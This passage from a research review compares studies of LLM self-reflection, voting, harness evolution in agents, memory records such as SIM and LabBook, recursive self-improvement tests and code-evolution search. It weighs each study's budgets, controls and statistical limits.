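Self-selection shows the same weakness in judgement more directly, because voting can use the same eight solutions that the model picks from. With the 1.5B model, the most common answer was right more often than the model's pick, by 8.0 points on GSM8K and 11.3 on MATH-500. With the 7B model, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, and neither was significant.

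The gap closed mainly because the larger model's picks agreed more often with the vote, meaning the most common answer. The 7B model's pick differed from the vote on only 8 GSM8K problems and 24 MATH-500 problems. When exactly one of the two was right, it was the model's pick 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. These percentages are based on very few problems, but they don't suggest that the model had become better than the vote at choosing answers.

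### A study that favours refinement

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026). In their method, a model writes eight independent solutions and puts each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction. A vote among the refined solutions then decides the answer. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method solved 58.0% of MATH-500, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrefined solutions. With a 7B model specialised in mathematics, the gain was much smaller, from 79.0% to 81.6%.

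The full method and plain voting each had eight solutions to vote on, but the full method used far more model calls. Each round of refinement takes three calls per solution, which brings the total to 104 per problem, compared with eight for plain voting. The written critiques also contributed little. When Bilal and colleagues removed them and had the model correct its solutions without one, the 1.5B model still solved 55.6% of problems.

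The baseline was also surprisingly weak. A single answer from the 1.5B model solved 26.2% of the problems, whereas the instruction-tuned version that Mirzaei used solved 47.3% of a sample from the same set. In Mirzaei's runs, a plain vote among eight solutions reached 58.0%, the same score as the refined solutions. The prompts and problem samples differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but much of the gain may have come from giving a weak model more chances to finish its answers properly.

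### Why later answers repeat earlier ones

Gu and colleagues found that independent solutions did better than solutions written after reading earlier ones, even with newer models. These models might be better at using an earlier solution because they write long chains of reasoning before they answer and often correct themselves along the way. The study used Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it compared votes among independent solutions with chains of eight solutions, in which the model read either its last solution or all earlier ones before writing the next.

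In the chains, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems with its answer and improve it. When asked to find problems, the Qwen3 models sometimes became less accurate as the chain grew. Models also did slightly better when they read only their last solution instead of all their previous ones.

Independent solutions did better even when the answer from a chain was also chosen by a vote among its solutions, so voting doesn't explain their advantage. They also did better when a perfect verifier picked out a correct solution, sometimes by a wider margin. The chains were therefore less likely to contain a correct answer.

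A chain can repeat a mistake from one attempt to the next, as happened on one of the competition problems. Qwen3-14B had to count certain triples of numbers whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. It assumed that the sums were spread evenly over all possible remainders and answered 147, but the correct answer was 735. Its next solution repeated the assumption in almost the same words and gave 147 again.

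Gu and colleagues also looked for a cause inside Qwen3-14B. They found that induction heads, parts of the model that help it continue patterns from earlier text, were active on earlier solutions whether those solutions were right or wrong. This fits the idea that the model copies its earlier work, but the evidence comes from examples of the model's activity. The researchers did not switch the heads off to see whether the answers became more varied.

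In a test on programming problems, having earlier programs in the prompt could raise Gemini 2.5 Flash's chance of success when it wrote only one new program, but it did better without them when it wrote several and a perfect verifier chose among them. Reading past work can thus improve the next attempt while making a larger set of attempts less varied.

The models reasoned for less time in the chains, so the independent solutions also used more computation. The gap might have been smaller if both had used the same number of reasoning tokens.

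### Reflections that leave the same fault in place

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on producing new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each model wrote or found four items per session, without copying or lightly altering existing test items.

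Only 59 of the 256 items met the rules. The models learned which items had failed, so they had some outside feedback. They then wrote themselves three kinds of advice: an explanation, keywords and instructions. They replaced the failed items using each kind of advice separately, and once without any. The average share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%.

When a replacement also failed, it failed in the same way as the original 85% of the time. Random matching would have produced a repeat 75% of the time, because a few kinds of failure, such as varying a known item, were very common. The excess over chance was about 11 points. Replacements written without advice repeated the fault at least as often, in 89% of cases, compared with 84% to 85% for the three kinds of advice. The reflections therefore did not cause the repetition, but they did little to prevent it.

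Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having another chance. Their strongest evidence is that replacements without advice did about as well as those with keywords or instructions. Replacements with explanations did better overall, by roughly one item, but the advantage was not significant in six of the eight models. Language models also graded the items and agreed only moderately with human graders, so some of the repeated faults may be grading errors.

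### Why agents in an environment may differ

The evidence against reflection is strongest for small models on short problems. Mirzaei tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and the larger models Gu and colleagues used are still well behind the systems of late 2026. A stronger model might recognise its own errors more often. But it would also make fewer of them, so a review would have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

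Voting also works only when software can compare the answers. Two solutions to a mathematics problem agree if they end in the same number, but two correct repairs to a large program may differ in every line. Mirzaei notes that on open-ended work, self-criticism would be compared with a weaker alternative, such as picking one attempt at random, and might well do better.

A reflection also adds a relatively large number of tokens on these problems, because a solution takes only a few hundred. When an agent's attempts are long, a short note adds a much smaller proportion.

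Outside feedback can also change the result. In another programming test, Gu and colleagues gave the chains the errors from every test, including the hidden ones that decide whether a program is correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14B model then did as well with chains as with independent programs, but a 7B model still did worse with chains. A real user would seldom have such complete tests, but an agent often learns facts from its environment that it could not have worked out in advance. In the household game, for example, the agent had to visit desk 1 to learn that the lamp was there.

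## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code

An agent can also store what it learns in its harness. After a failed attempt, a model might add a rule to the agent's instructions, write a new tool or change the code that decides when the agent may stop. Researchers call a repeated cycle of testing and editing the harness "harness evolution". Each round runs the agent on the tasks again, so a higher final score may come from the extra attempts.

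In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two explanations for agents' gains, remembering earlier attempts and simply trying again. They found that earlier studies had not compared harness evolution with simple retries on the same budget, and had reported final scores on the benchmark that guided the search.

### Four ways to use five attempts

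The main experiment used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The initial harness gave the model a single tool for running shell commands and no memory. Each of four procedures could make five attempts per task:

- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts with the initial harness. These are memoryless retries.
- **Sequential refinement** also keeps the initial harness, but each attempt after the first begins with a summary of the previous one.
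- **Harness evolution** runs the agent once on every task. A second agent, driven by the same model, reads reports on all the attempts and edits the one harness that all tasks share. This happens for five rounds.
- **Single-task revision**, which the paper calls harness scaling, edits a separate copy of the harness for each task after each attempt.

Wang and colleagues ran everything both without and with unit tests. With tests, the procedures that learn from earlier attempts also received a pass or fail result for each attempt. The table gives averages over the three models, with two runs per model.

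| Procedure | Score without tests | Pass@1 with tests | Pass@5 with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, initial harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Single-task revision | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, five rounds of harness evolution produced slightly worse results overall than a single attempt with the initial harness. The loss came from GPT-5.4, which fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, while the other two models gained one or two points. Parallel sampling raised all three models' scores.

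The procedures chose their final answers differently, however. In parallel sampling, the model made five attempts and picked the one it judged best. Sequential refinement and single-task revision submitted the last attempt, and harness evolution submitted one attempt made with the last harness. Some of parallel sampling's lead may come from having five candidates to choose from. The model was not especially good at choosing. It gained about 4 points from the five attempts, and always picking the best one would have gained about 14.

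### What the unit tests change

With tests, parallel sampling's pass@1 of 82.0% equals the agent's pass@5, because the tests picked out a successful attempt whenever there was one among the five. It therefore can't be compared directly with harness evolution's 69.7%, which is the success rate of a single attempt. A single attempt with the initial harness succeeded 67.6% of the time. The evolved harness raised this by 2.1 points, which may be noise, since GPT-5.4 mini's single-attempt score with the initial harness differed by 2.5 points between the first set of runs (59.4%) and the second (56.9%).

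Pass@5 compares the procedures more fairly because it applies the same rule to all of them. By this measure, harness evolution scored 3.0 percentage points lower than memoryless retries. Most of this gap came from GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 64.6% of tasks with harness evolution and 74.1% with retries. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with harness evolution (89.3%) than with retries (87.1%).

Both procedures that kept a memory for each task beat memoryless retries with all three models. On average, sequential refinement was ahead by 5.1 points and single-task revision by 3.6. Wang and colleagues treat sequential refinement as a simple baseline, but it is also an agent with memory, much like Reflexion. Their Terminal-Bench results are evidence against editing a shared harness, and some evidence for telling an agent what happened on its last attempt at the same task. They report no confidence intervals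 for these differences, and they matched the number of attempts but not the number of tokens.

Doubling the budget to ten attempts, tested only with Claude Opus 4.6, gave similar results. Memoryless retries solved 88.7% of the tasks, sequential refinement 93.1%, single-task revision 94.4% and harness evolution 86.5%. Without tests, the extra attempts did not help, and parallel sampling and single-task revision both solved 73.6%.

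The edits were sensible. In one task, the agent had to recover data from a damaged database log, but on its first attempt it deleted the log by opening the database before making a copy. Single-task revision added a rule to back up the files first, and the next attempt succeeded. In another task, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset, and the edit added facts about that dataset to the prompt.

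Wang and colleagues conclude that most edits recorded the fix for one task, which a competent agent could often have found again. These edits saved time on tasks the agent could already solve but seldom helped it solve tasks it had persistently failed. The growing prompt may also have offset some of the benefit. Their examples are all tasks that went from failure to success, and a plain retry might have solved some of them too.

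### Does an evolved harness help on new tasks?

A harness that took hundreds of attempts to develop could still be worthwhile if it helped on later tasks. To test this, Wang and colleagues divided Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test.

| Model | Initial harness, 34 new tasks | Evolved harness, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
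| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The average did not change, and ten rounds of evolution with Claude Opus 4.6 did no better, scoring 63.0%. The paper attributes this to severe overfitting, meaning that the edits suited only the training tasks. But harness evolution had raised pass@1 by only 2.1 points even when the search and the final test used the same tasks, so there was little improvement to lose. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could also have missed a real gain of a few points.

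### Long games, where editing the harness helped

Wang and colleagues suspected that a better harness could help only a little on Terminal-Bench, because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks the models can solve. They therefore tried two sets of games in which the agent has to work out unfamiliar rules and gets detailed feedback as it plays. They report that single-task revision scored 80% higher than sequential refinement on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% higher on the games in EdgeBench, in relative terms.

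| Games and model | Sequential refinement | Single-task revision | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 | +34.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 38.2 | +17.1 |
| EdgeBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | 54.7 | +6.4 |
| EdgeBench, GPT-5.4 | 45.9 | 49.8 | +3.9 |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games with no instructions. The experiment used its 25 public games, with up to 2,000 actions in each. The score for a level depends on the square of the ratio of a human's action count to the agent's, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a human gets a quarter of the points. This exaggerates differences in efficiency. The number of levels completed per game rose by about 37% for both models, from 4.5 to 6.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 3.5 to 4.8 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

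The gain on the ARC-AGI-3 games is unlikely to be luck, although the paper doesn't report repeated runs and scores on single games varied widely. With Claude Opus 4.8, single-task revision scored higher in 19 games, lower in 4 and the same in 2. If the two procedures were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

Both agents in this comparison used VISTA, a harness built for visual games. A third version could keep written notes about the game but could not create tools. Notes alone raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 59.3, and tools and other additions raised it to 77.5. For GPT-5.6 Terra, notes added 4.8 points, and the tools and other additions added another 12.3.

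In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to compare small symbols, but it misread their size from the image. With only notes, it tried one combination after another and completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions. A retry wouldn't change how the model sees the image, so the misreading resembles the claims of optimality in DecompGym, where the agent made nearly the same mistake every time.

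The experiments on both sets of games left out memoryless retries, in which an agent would divide the 2,000 actions among several fresh starts and keep the best result. The baseline agent played one long run, revised its strategy as it went and, on ARC-AGI-3, could look back at earlier images. The results show that an agent with tools and notes of its own can beat one that has only the record of its play, but not how either would compare with memoryless retries.

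Wang and colleagues also left harness editing out of their budgets. They argue that it would add little, and that counting it would only strengthen the case for simple retries. This holds for Terminal-Bench, where harness evolution lost, but in the games, leaving out such work favours the method that won. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times, but only actions in the game counted towards the limit.

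EdgeBench is stricter in this respect because both agents had the same 12 hours. Its five games include running a theme park and exploring a dungeon. Single-task revision scored higher in seven of the ten game-model pairs. However, each pair had only two runs, so the evidence is much weaker than for ARC-AGI-3. The agents also started from the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex, which probably left less to improve.

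Newer models may leave even less room for improvement. The experiment deliberately used weaker models because, according to Wang and colleagues, VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5.

### Remembering earlier edits

The model that edits a harness can also have a memory. It might record why it made each edit, which tasks the edit was meant to fix and what happened. Without such a record, it could repeat an edit that has already failed or remove a check without access to the reason it was added.

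Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a record of this kind, called SIM, in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*. For each recurring problem, such as an agent stopping too early, SIM lists the edits tried so far, the reasons for them, and their predicted and actual results. The model that proposes edits and the model that chooses among them both read the whole record.

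The best evidence comes from ten repetitions of one experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each, the system first evolved a harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, then continued from it on the newer Terminal-Bench 4, once with SIM and once without. Both continuations ran for ten rounds, with five proposed edits per round, and were scored on held-out tasks.

| | Average score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Before the second benchmark's rounds | 18.36% |
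| After ten rounds without SIM | 19.33% |
| After ten rounds with SIM | 21.70% |

SIM scored higher in nine of the ten pairs, by an average of 2.36 points (95% interval 1.05 to 3.68). This is one of the few results in the field based on repeated runs of the whole improvement process, but its scope is narrow. The held-out set had 33 tasks with five attempts at each, so the gain amounts to about four more successes in 165 attempts. The interval reflects variation between runs of the process and is little guide to results on other tasks.

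The version without SIM also had a memory, which held the feedback and code changes from its own rounds on the second benchmark but not the history of the inherited harness. In one case, that harness contained a check that stopped the agent from finishing too early. Without SIM, the model tightened the check, twice had to repair the deadlocks this caused, and wrongly treated the check as its own addition. With SIM, the model had access to the reason for the check and extended it to the new tasks.

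Yu and colleagues also report gains of 2.43 to 4.35 points over the version without SIM in all six transfers to new benchmarks, and gains of 3.60 to 11.33 points in all four transfers from Claude Opus 5.5 to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each figure comes from a single run. In the ten repetitions, SIM's advantage had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the smaller single-run gains could easily have been different in another run.

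In the six benchmark transfers, scores with a record that listed only the diagnosed problems, without the edits and their results, ranged from 1.82 points lower to 2.40 points higher than with no record. This suggests that the useful part of a record is the outcomes of attempted fixes, although the same caution about single runs applies.

In another test, the harness and SIM were passed down through four generations of Gemini models. They did better than a newly evolved harness for two of the three later generations and slightly worse for the newest, Gemini 4 Argon (94.8% against 95.6%). The inherited harness had also gone through more rounds of editing in total, so this test cannot isolate the value of the memory.

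Unlike Wang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found that evolving a harness on one half of a benchmark raised scores on the other half, by 2.75 to 6.41 points in six settings. Their larger search may be one reason. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they ran ten rounds with five proposals per round, and tested each proposal with five attempts at each of 44 tasks, which can take up to 11,000 attempts. The five rounds in Wang and colleagues' test on new tasks took 225 attempts.

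A search that large also uses a lot of compute compared with retrying. Even without counting the compute used for edits, its 11,000 attempts would be enough for one extra retry on each of 11,000 later tasks. Yu and colleagues don't compare their evolved harnesses with retries at any budget.

In a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) gave the model that writes an agent's playbook a lasting memory of its own, but this did not reliably beat an ACE-style baseline on AppWorld, a benchmark with related tasks and recurring interfaces. The agents met each task only once and built up the playbook with the ACE method. The result was the same for both versions of the playbook-writing model that Hu tested, one of which had first practised through offline retries. With a smaller model, the playbook grew much longer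 and the agent did worse.

The two results may differ because the systems get different feedback on their edits. SIM records how an edit performed over many attempts at a fixed set of tasks. In Hu's setting, the agent never sees the same task twice, so it is hard to tell whether a change to the playbook helped or the next task was easier. SIM also edits code, while Hu's agent edits prompt text, and no experiment has varied the feedback and what is edited separately.

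Hu also found that failures can be misleading. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark, agents that adapted did not consistently do better than agents that didn't. An automated audit of 74 frequently failed tasks found benchmark faults in all of them and clear agent mistakes in only 35. An improver that treats every failure as the agent's fault would write many useless or harmful lessons from such tasks. Because the audit covered only frequently failed tasks, it doesn't show how common the faults are in Toolathlon as a whole.

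### What would count as recursive self-improvement

Researchers often describe these agents as recursively self-improving, meaning that they improve the process by which they improve. A rising score isn't enough to show this, because an unchanged model could keep proposing edits to its prompts, tools and code while a test kept only the good ones. The score would then rise without the model getting any better at proposing edits. The gains would come from repeated tries at editing, just as gains on a task can come from repeated attempts rather than from remembering earlier ones.

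Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) set out two controls in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review mainly about robots. They call the component that revises the learning procedure the "improver".

A frozen-knowledge control keeps the improver but removes what it learned from earlier repairs. The improvers with and without that knowledge are then tested on new failures with the same resources. If the one with the knowledge produces better procedures, the knowledge has made it a better improver, because the two would do equally well if the gains came only from more trials or computing.

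In a fixed-improver control, the original improver makes every revision while the rest of the system develops. If a system that also revises its improver does better than this control, then changing the improver mattered, but the comparison doesn't show which piece of acquired knowledge was responsible.

Luo and colleagues require two results before they attribute a gain to recursion. Let I₀ be an improver with its original knowledge and I₁ the same improver with what it has learned. Let J be learners' score on new failures under the procedures an improver writes.

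1. J(I₁) must be higher than J(I₀), so that the acquired knowledge makes the improver better.
2. The improver I₁ then revises itself twice from the same records, once with the acquired knowledge and once without it. The first revision must score higher than both I₁ and the second revision.

The second condition excludes self-revisions that change nothing or that the improver could have made without having learned anything. Both conditions require matched budgets and failures that were not used for learning.

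SIM's paired experiment comes close to a frozen-knowledge control, since both arms start with the same harness and use the same models to edit it. But the arm with SIM also had better records during the second benchmark, so the gain may not come entirely from the inherited knowledge. A cleaner control would start with an empty SIM and fill it the same way. The experiment measures how well the edited agent does its tasks, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether the memory helped the editing models improve themselves. By the review's definitions, the result is evidence that stored experience helps later learning, which is a weaker claim than either condition.

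Some systems have done better when the agent making the edits could itself improve than when it stayed fixed. According to Luo and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, kept improving when improved agents made the edits, but its gains soon tapered off when the original agent made all of them. A similar system called HyperAgents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. Its median score was 0.372 when the agent making the edits could also edit itself and 0.213 when that agent was fixed, with five runs of each.

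A third system, VERSE, gives weaker support. It solved 41.05% of held-out programming tasks when it revised its own improver and 39.20% when the improver was fixed, with one run of each. When VERSE could not run its edits to test them, self-revision produced no harness better than the first. Luo and colleagues found no robot system that had met either of their two conditions in a controlled test.

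### The ignition test

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, asked whether an evolved agent is better at improving agents. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the new version if it gets a higher grade on hidden data. Every version has the same dollar budget for each task, which covers its tokens and running its programs.

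Over an eight-day run, the outer loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company Weco had developed by hand over two years scored 0.749. The final evolved agent also matched or beat the hand-built one on four benchmarks not used in the search, so the edits carried over to new tasks.

Several of these edits made the agent remember less. The first version put the full history of earlier programs and their output into its prompts. The final version used a short summary and, when errors were frequent, a list of up to three recurring ones. On two of the benchmarks, its prompts were about 50 times shorter, which left money for more attempts within the same budget. Since the search policy changed as well, the experiment doesn't show how much the shorter prompts contributed. Another edit repaired a scoring script that failed all of a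 task's test cases if one of them crashed. This repair may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

The hand-built agent ran the outer loop throughout that run. Srikanth and colleagues replaced it with an evolved agent in what they call the ignition test. They took the best version from the first 50 steps and had it rewrite a copy of itself for another 50 steps. For comparison, they had the hand-built agent rewrite the same starting version. They ran each arm three times.

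The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with the hand-built one. The evolved agent's average levelled off after about 20 steps and the hand-built agent's after about 40, which could mean the evolved agent finds improvements sooner. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because results varied too much between runs for three runs per arm to answer either question. More runs, with a full evaluation of each final agent on outside benchmarks, would have been too expensive.

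The ignition test is a fixed-improver control, because the comparison arm kept the improver that had made all the earlier edits. To pass, the evolved agent would have had to produce clearly better agents from the same start and budget, preferably on tasks outside the selection set. Even a clear tie would not show whether evolution had made the agent any better at improving agents, because it descends from a simpler research agent that started at 0.703, and the hand-built agent it was compared with was stronger from the beginning. A third arm with the simpler agent in the outer loop would answer that question.

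## Experiments on searching for better programs and research results

Many research tasks have no point at which an agent has succeeded and can stop. The agent may need to make a program faster, pack circles more tightly into a square, or train a better language model in ten minutes. It can make hundreds or thousands of proposals. An evaluator scores each one, and only the best counts.

The usual approach is code evolution. The software picks one or more earlier programs from a database, puts them in a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for a better version. It runs the new program, stores it with its score and repeats. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, found new results in mathematics this way, and OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are open-source systems of the same kind. These systems edit the answer itself, unlike agents that edit their own harness.

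The memoryless alternative is best-of-N sampling, which makes N independent attempts and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Its best score also rises with more samples, so a rising score is no evidence that the database helps.

### What a search can keep

The simplest form of memory is keeping the best program found so far. A search can also keep a record of earlier proposals' ideas and scores for the model to read. An agent that works in one long session keeps the whole conversation, including its reasoning about every attempt.

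Remembering only the best program so far can help a search a great deal. Suppose ten parts of a program need improvement, and a model that rewrites one part has a 10% chance of getting it right. If a single proposal has to get all ten right, the model will need ten billion proposals on average. If each proposal instead rewrites one part at random and the search keeps every improvement, it will need about 290.

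This advantage disappears if the best solution shares nothing with the current one. The search may then use its budget refining a program that can't get much better, while an independent attempt could start from a different design.

### Independent sampling at $20 per problem

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested ShinkaEvolve against two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, which covered 500 to 800 proposals from ShinkaEvolve.

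The first baseline was independent sampling, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs from scratch and the best one counted. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, has a limited memory. It starts with 20 independent programs. In each later round, every program comes from a prompt containing three programs from the previous round and their scores. The software picks these three at random from those that ran without errors, so it doesn't favour higher-scoring ones. After ten rounds, it starts again from scratch.

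Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling beat it on four. Each method also tied with ShinkaEvolve on two problems.

| Comparison | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling against ShinkaEvolve | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Conditioned sampling against ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Conditioned sampling against independent sampling | 4 | 3 | 2 |

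Independent sampling therefore lost to ShinkaEvolve more often than it won. The results support the paper's main claim, that ShinkaEvolve's elaborate machinery adds little, but they don't show that memory is useless. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so small differences could be due to chance. It also used two cheaper Gemini models alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models being compared differed slightly.

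Gideoni and colleagues found that other choices could matter more than the search method. One problem was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse, perhaps because the prompt's designers had written the hints to prevent ShinkaEvolve's typical errors.

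On another problem, the uncertainty inequality, all three methods lowered the best earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

Memory appeared more useful in a test on ten machine learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours. Conditioned sampling beat independent sampling in seven of them. It also matched or beat AIDE, a code-evolution system designed for such competitions, in six, while independent sampling did so in two. First drafts almost never ran on these tasks, so both baselines could debug a program until it worked. On ten other optimization problems, with 50 programs each, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

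### LabBook and the value of old programs

*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for memory. Its agent keeps a complete log of programs and results, and a short notebook that it rewrites after every proposal. Each new prompt contains the notebook, the latest program with its result, and the best score so far. The agent can then query the log up to five times for a list of scores, an old program or the full result of an old attempt.

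One test problem, a version of the Heilbronn problem, was to place 13 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible relative to the area the points enclose. After 30 proposals with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, best-of-N had levelled off near 0.633 on the benchmark's scale, while the full system had reached 0.945.

Yuan and colleagues ran the same comparison on nine tasks, including database scheduling and vehicle routing. To average across the tasks, they first divided each version's score by the best score any version achieved on that task.

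| Version | Heilbronn score | Average over nine tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LabBook | 0.945 | 0.998 | $0.140 |
| No notebook, but access to the log | 0.887 | 0.979 | $0.143 |
| Every earlier program and result in the prompt | 0.889 | 0.949 | $0.315 |
| Notebook, latest attempt and best program | 0.899 | 0.941 | $0.150 |
| Notebook and latest attempt, no log | about 0.633 | 0.906 | $0.148 |
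| Best-of-N | about 0.633 | 0.873 | $0.118 |

Spending the same amount on best-of-N would have bought only about six more proposals, which is unlikely to close the gap. But the comparison has only one figure per version and no confidence intervals, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

Most of the benefit seems to come from access to old programs. Removing the notebook lowered the average by about 2 points, while removing the log lowered it by 9. On the Heilbronn problem, the agent with the notebook but no log did no better than best-of-N. It still had the latest program, but if a new idea failed, it couldn't go back to the exact code of an earlier, better program.

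In a longer run on that problem, the agent reached 0.9452 at proposal 33 and then failed to improve on it 43 times. At proposal 77, it fetched the program from proposal 33, added two new optimization steps and reached 0.9473. A search that always starts from its best program would also have had that code, but not the notes on what had failed in between.

### Why the two results differ

Best-of-N spent about 12 cents per task in the LabBook experiment, whereas independent sampling had $20 per problem in the study by Gideoni and colleagues. Independent sampling relies on rare good programs, and 30 samples from a cheap model may contain none. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern with 64 proposals per run. The task was to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Over ten runs of each method, three forms of code evolution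 kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few samples.

But a larger budget doesn't always let independent sampling catch up. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, ran thousands of proposals on three problems and varied only which program the model had to edit. In repeated sampling, the model always edited the original program, while in Hill Sampling it edited the best program so far. Neither method used any other memory, and both had the same number of proposals.

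On circle packing, with 12,800 proposals per run, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score. On Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, which asks how small the worst-case overlap between a function and its complement can be, repeated sampling had a good average, but none of its three runs matched Hill Sampling's best run. On a problem about sums and differences of sets of numbers, all methods did about equally well, even with 38,400 proposals.

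The problem therefore explains part of the difference, and the studies partly agree on which problems memory helps with. Gideoni and colleagues also got a better circle packing from conditioned sampling than from independent sampling. On their version of the Heilbronn problem, with 11 points in a triangle, conditioned sampling reached 0.0365, the same as AlphaEvolve, while independent sampling reached 0.0334. On the sums and differences problem, independent sampling did best with 1.124, compared with 1.118 for conditioned sampling and 1.110 for ShinkaEvolve. Hill Sampling also stopped at 1.110 on that problem, after only two rounds.

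Packing points or circles suits step-by-step improvement because a small adjustment often gives a slightly better arrangement. A program for sums and differences may need a different construction, which edits to the current best program are unlikely to produce.

The starting program also matters. A memoryless search that edits a weak starting program once per attempt can't go far from it, while one that writes from scratch can choose any design. Gideoni and colleagues let their independent baseline write from scratch, but Beck and colleagues had theirs edit the original code, which may have held it back. Without the original program and its hints, Hill Sampling reached the same best score on circle packing but did much worse on the Erdős problem.

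### Training research without a record of earlier trials

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a search that already keeps its best program also gains from a record of its other attempts. The test uses a contest called Parameter Golf, in which entrants train a small language model to predict text well, within limits of ten minutes for training, ten minutes for evaluation and 16 megabytes for the result. The score is the average number of bits the model needs per byte of text, so lower is better.

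Ten Claude Opus 4.7 agents, each with its own speciality, edited the training program and submitted 200 trials. In the normal run, they could read a shared record of hypotheses, code changes, scores and failures, which Ning and colleagues call lineage. For the comparison run, the researchers removed the record from the prompts, disabled the tools for inspecting old programs and blocked shell commands that read the record's files. They had to block these commands because 57.9% of the shell commands they could analyse from the normal run had read those files.

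The agents without the record still had the current best program, its score, general instructions and their own reasoning within a session. The experiment therefore compares two forms of memory and does not test agents with no memory.

| | With the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements on the best score in 200 trials | 16 | 3 |
| Final score, from a start of 1.0810 | 1.0731 | 1.0774 |
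| Trials that exceeded the evaluation time limit | 19.0% | 61.5% |

Without the record, the search achieved a little under half of the improvement and found nothing better in its last 125 trials. Much of the difference may have arisen because only the record showed that the best program was already close to the evaluation time limit. A sentence about the limit in each prompt might have prevented many of the wasted trials.

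A third run suggests that the record did more than this. Ten agents with identical instructions and access to the record exceeded the time limit in 59.0% of trials, almost as often as the specialists without the record, but they found ten improvements and reached 1.0745. The evidence is only suggestive, because each setup was run once and the agents in the third run also had different instructions from the specialists.

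A record can also preserve a failure that is worth repairing. In a longer run, one trial had a promising score, but its result was 2,056 bytes over the size limit. Nine trials later, an agent used the same idea, saved enough space elsewhere and set a new best score. A search that keeps only its best valid program would have discarded the oversized trial.

### Starting again from the best program

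*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. They found that long-running agents do better if they periodically discard everything except the best program and its score. New agents with empty contexts then continue from that program.

The clearest test used a programming contest in which a program adds points to a grid by completing rectangles. Tan and colleagues took searches that had stopped making much progress and gave each agent 30 more proposals. In one version the agents kept their sessions and files, and in the other they lost them.

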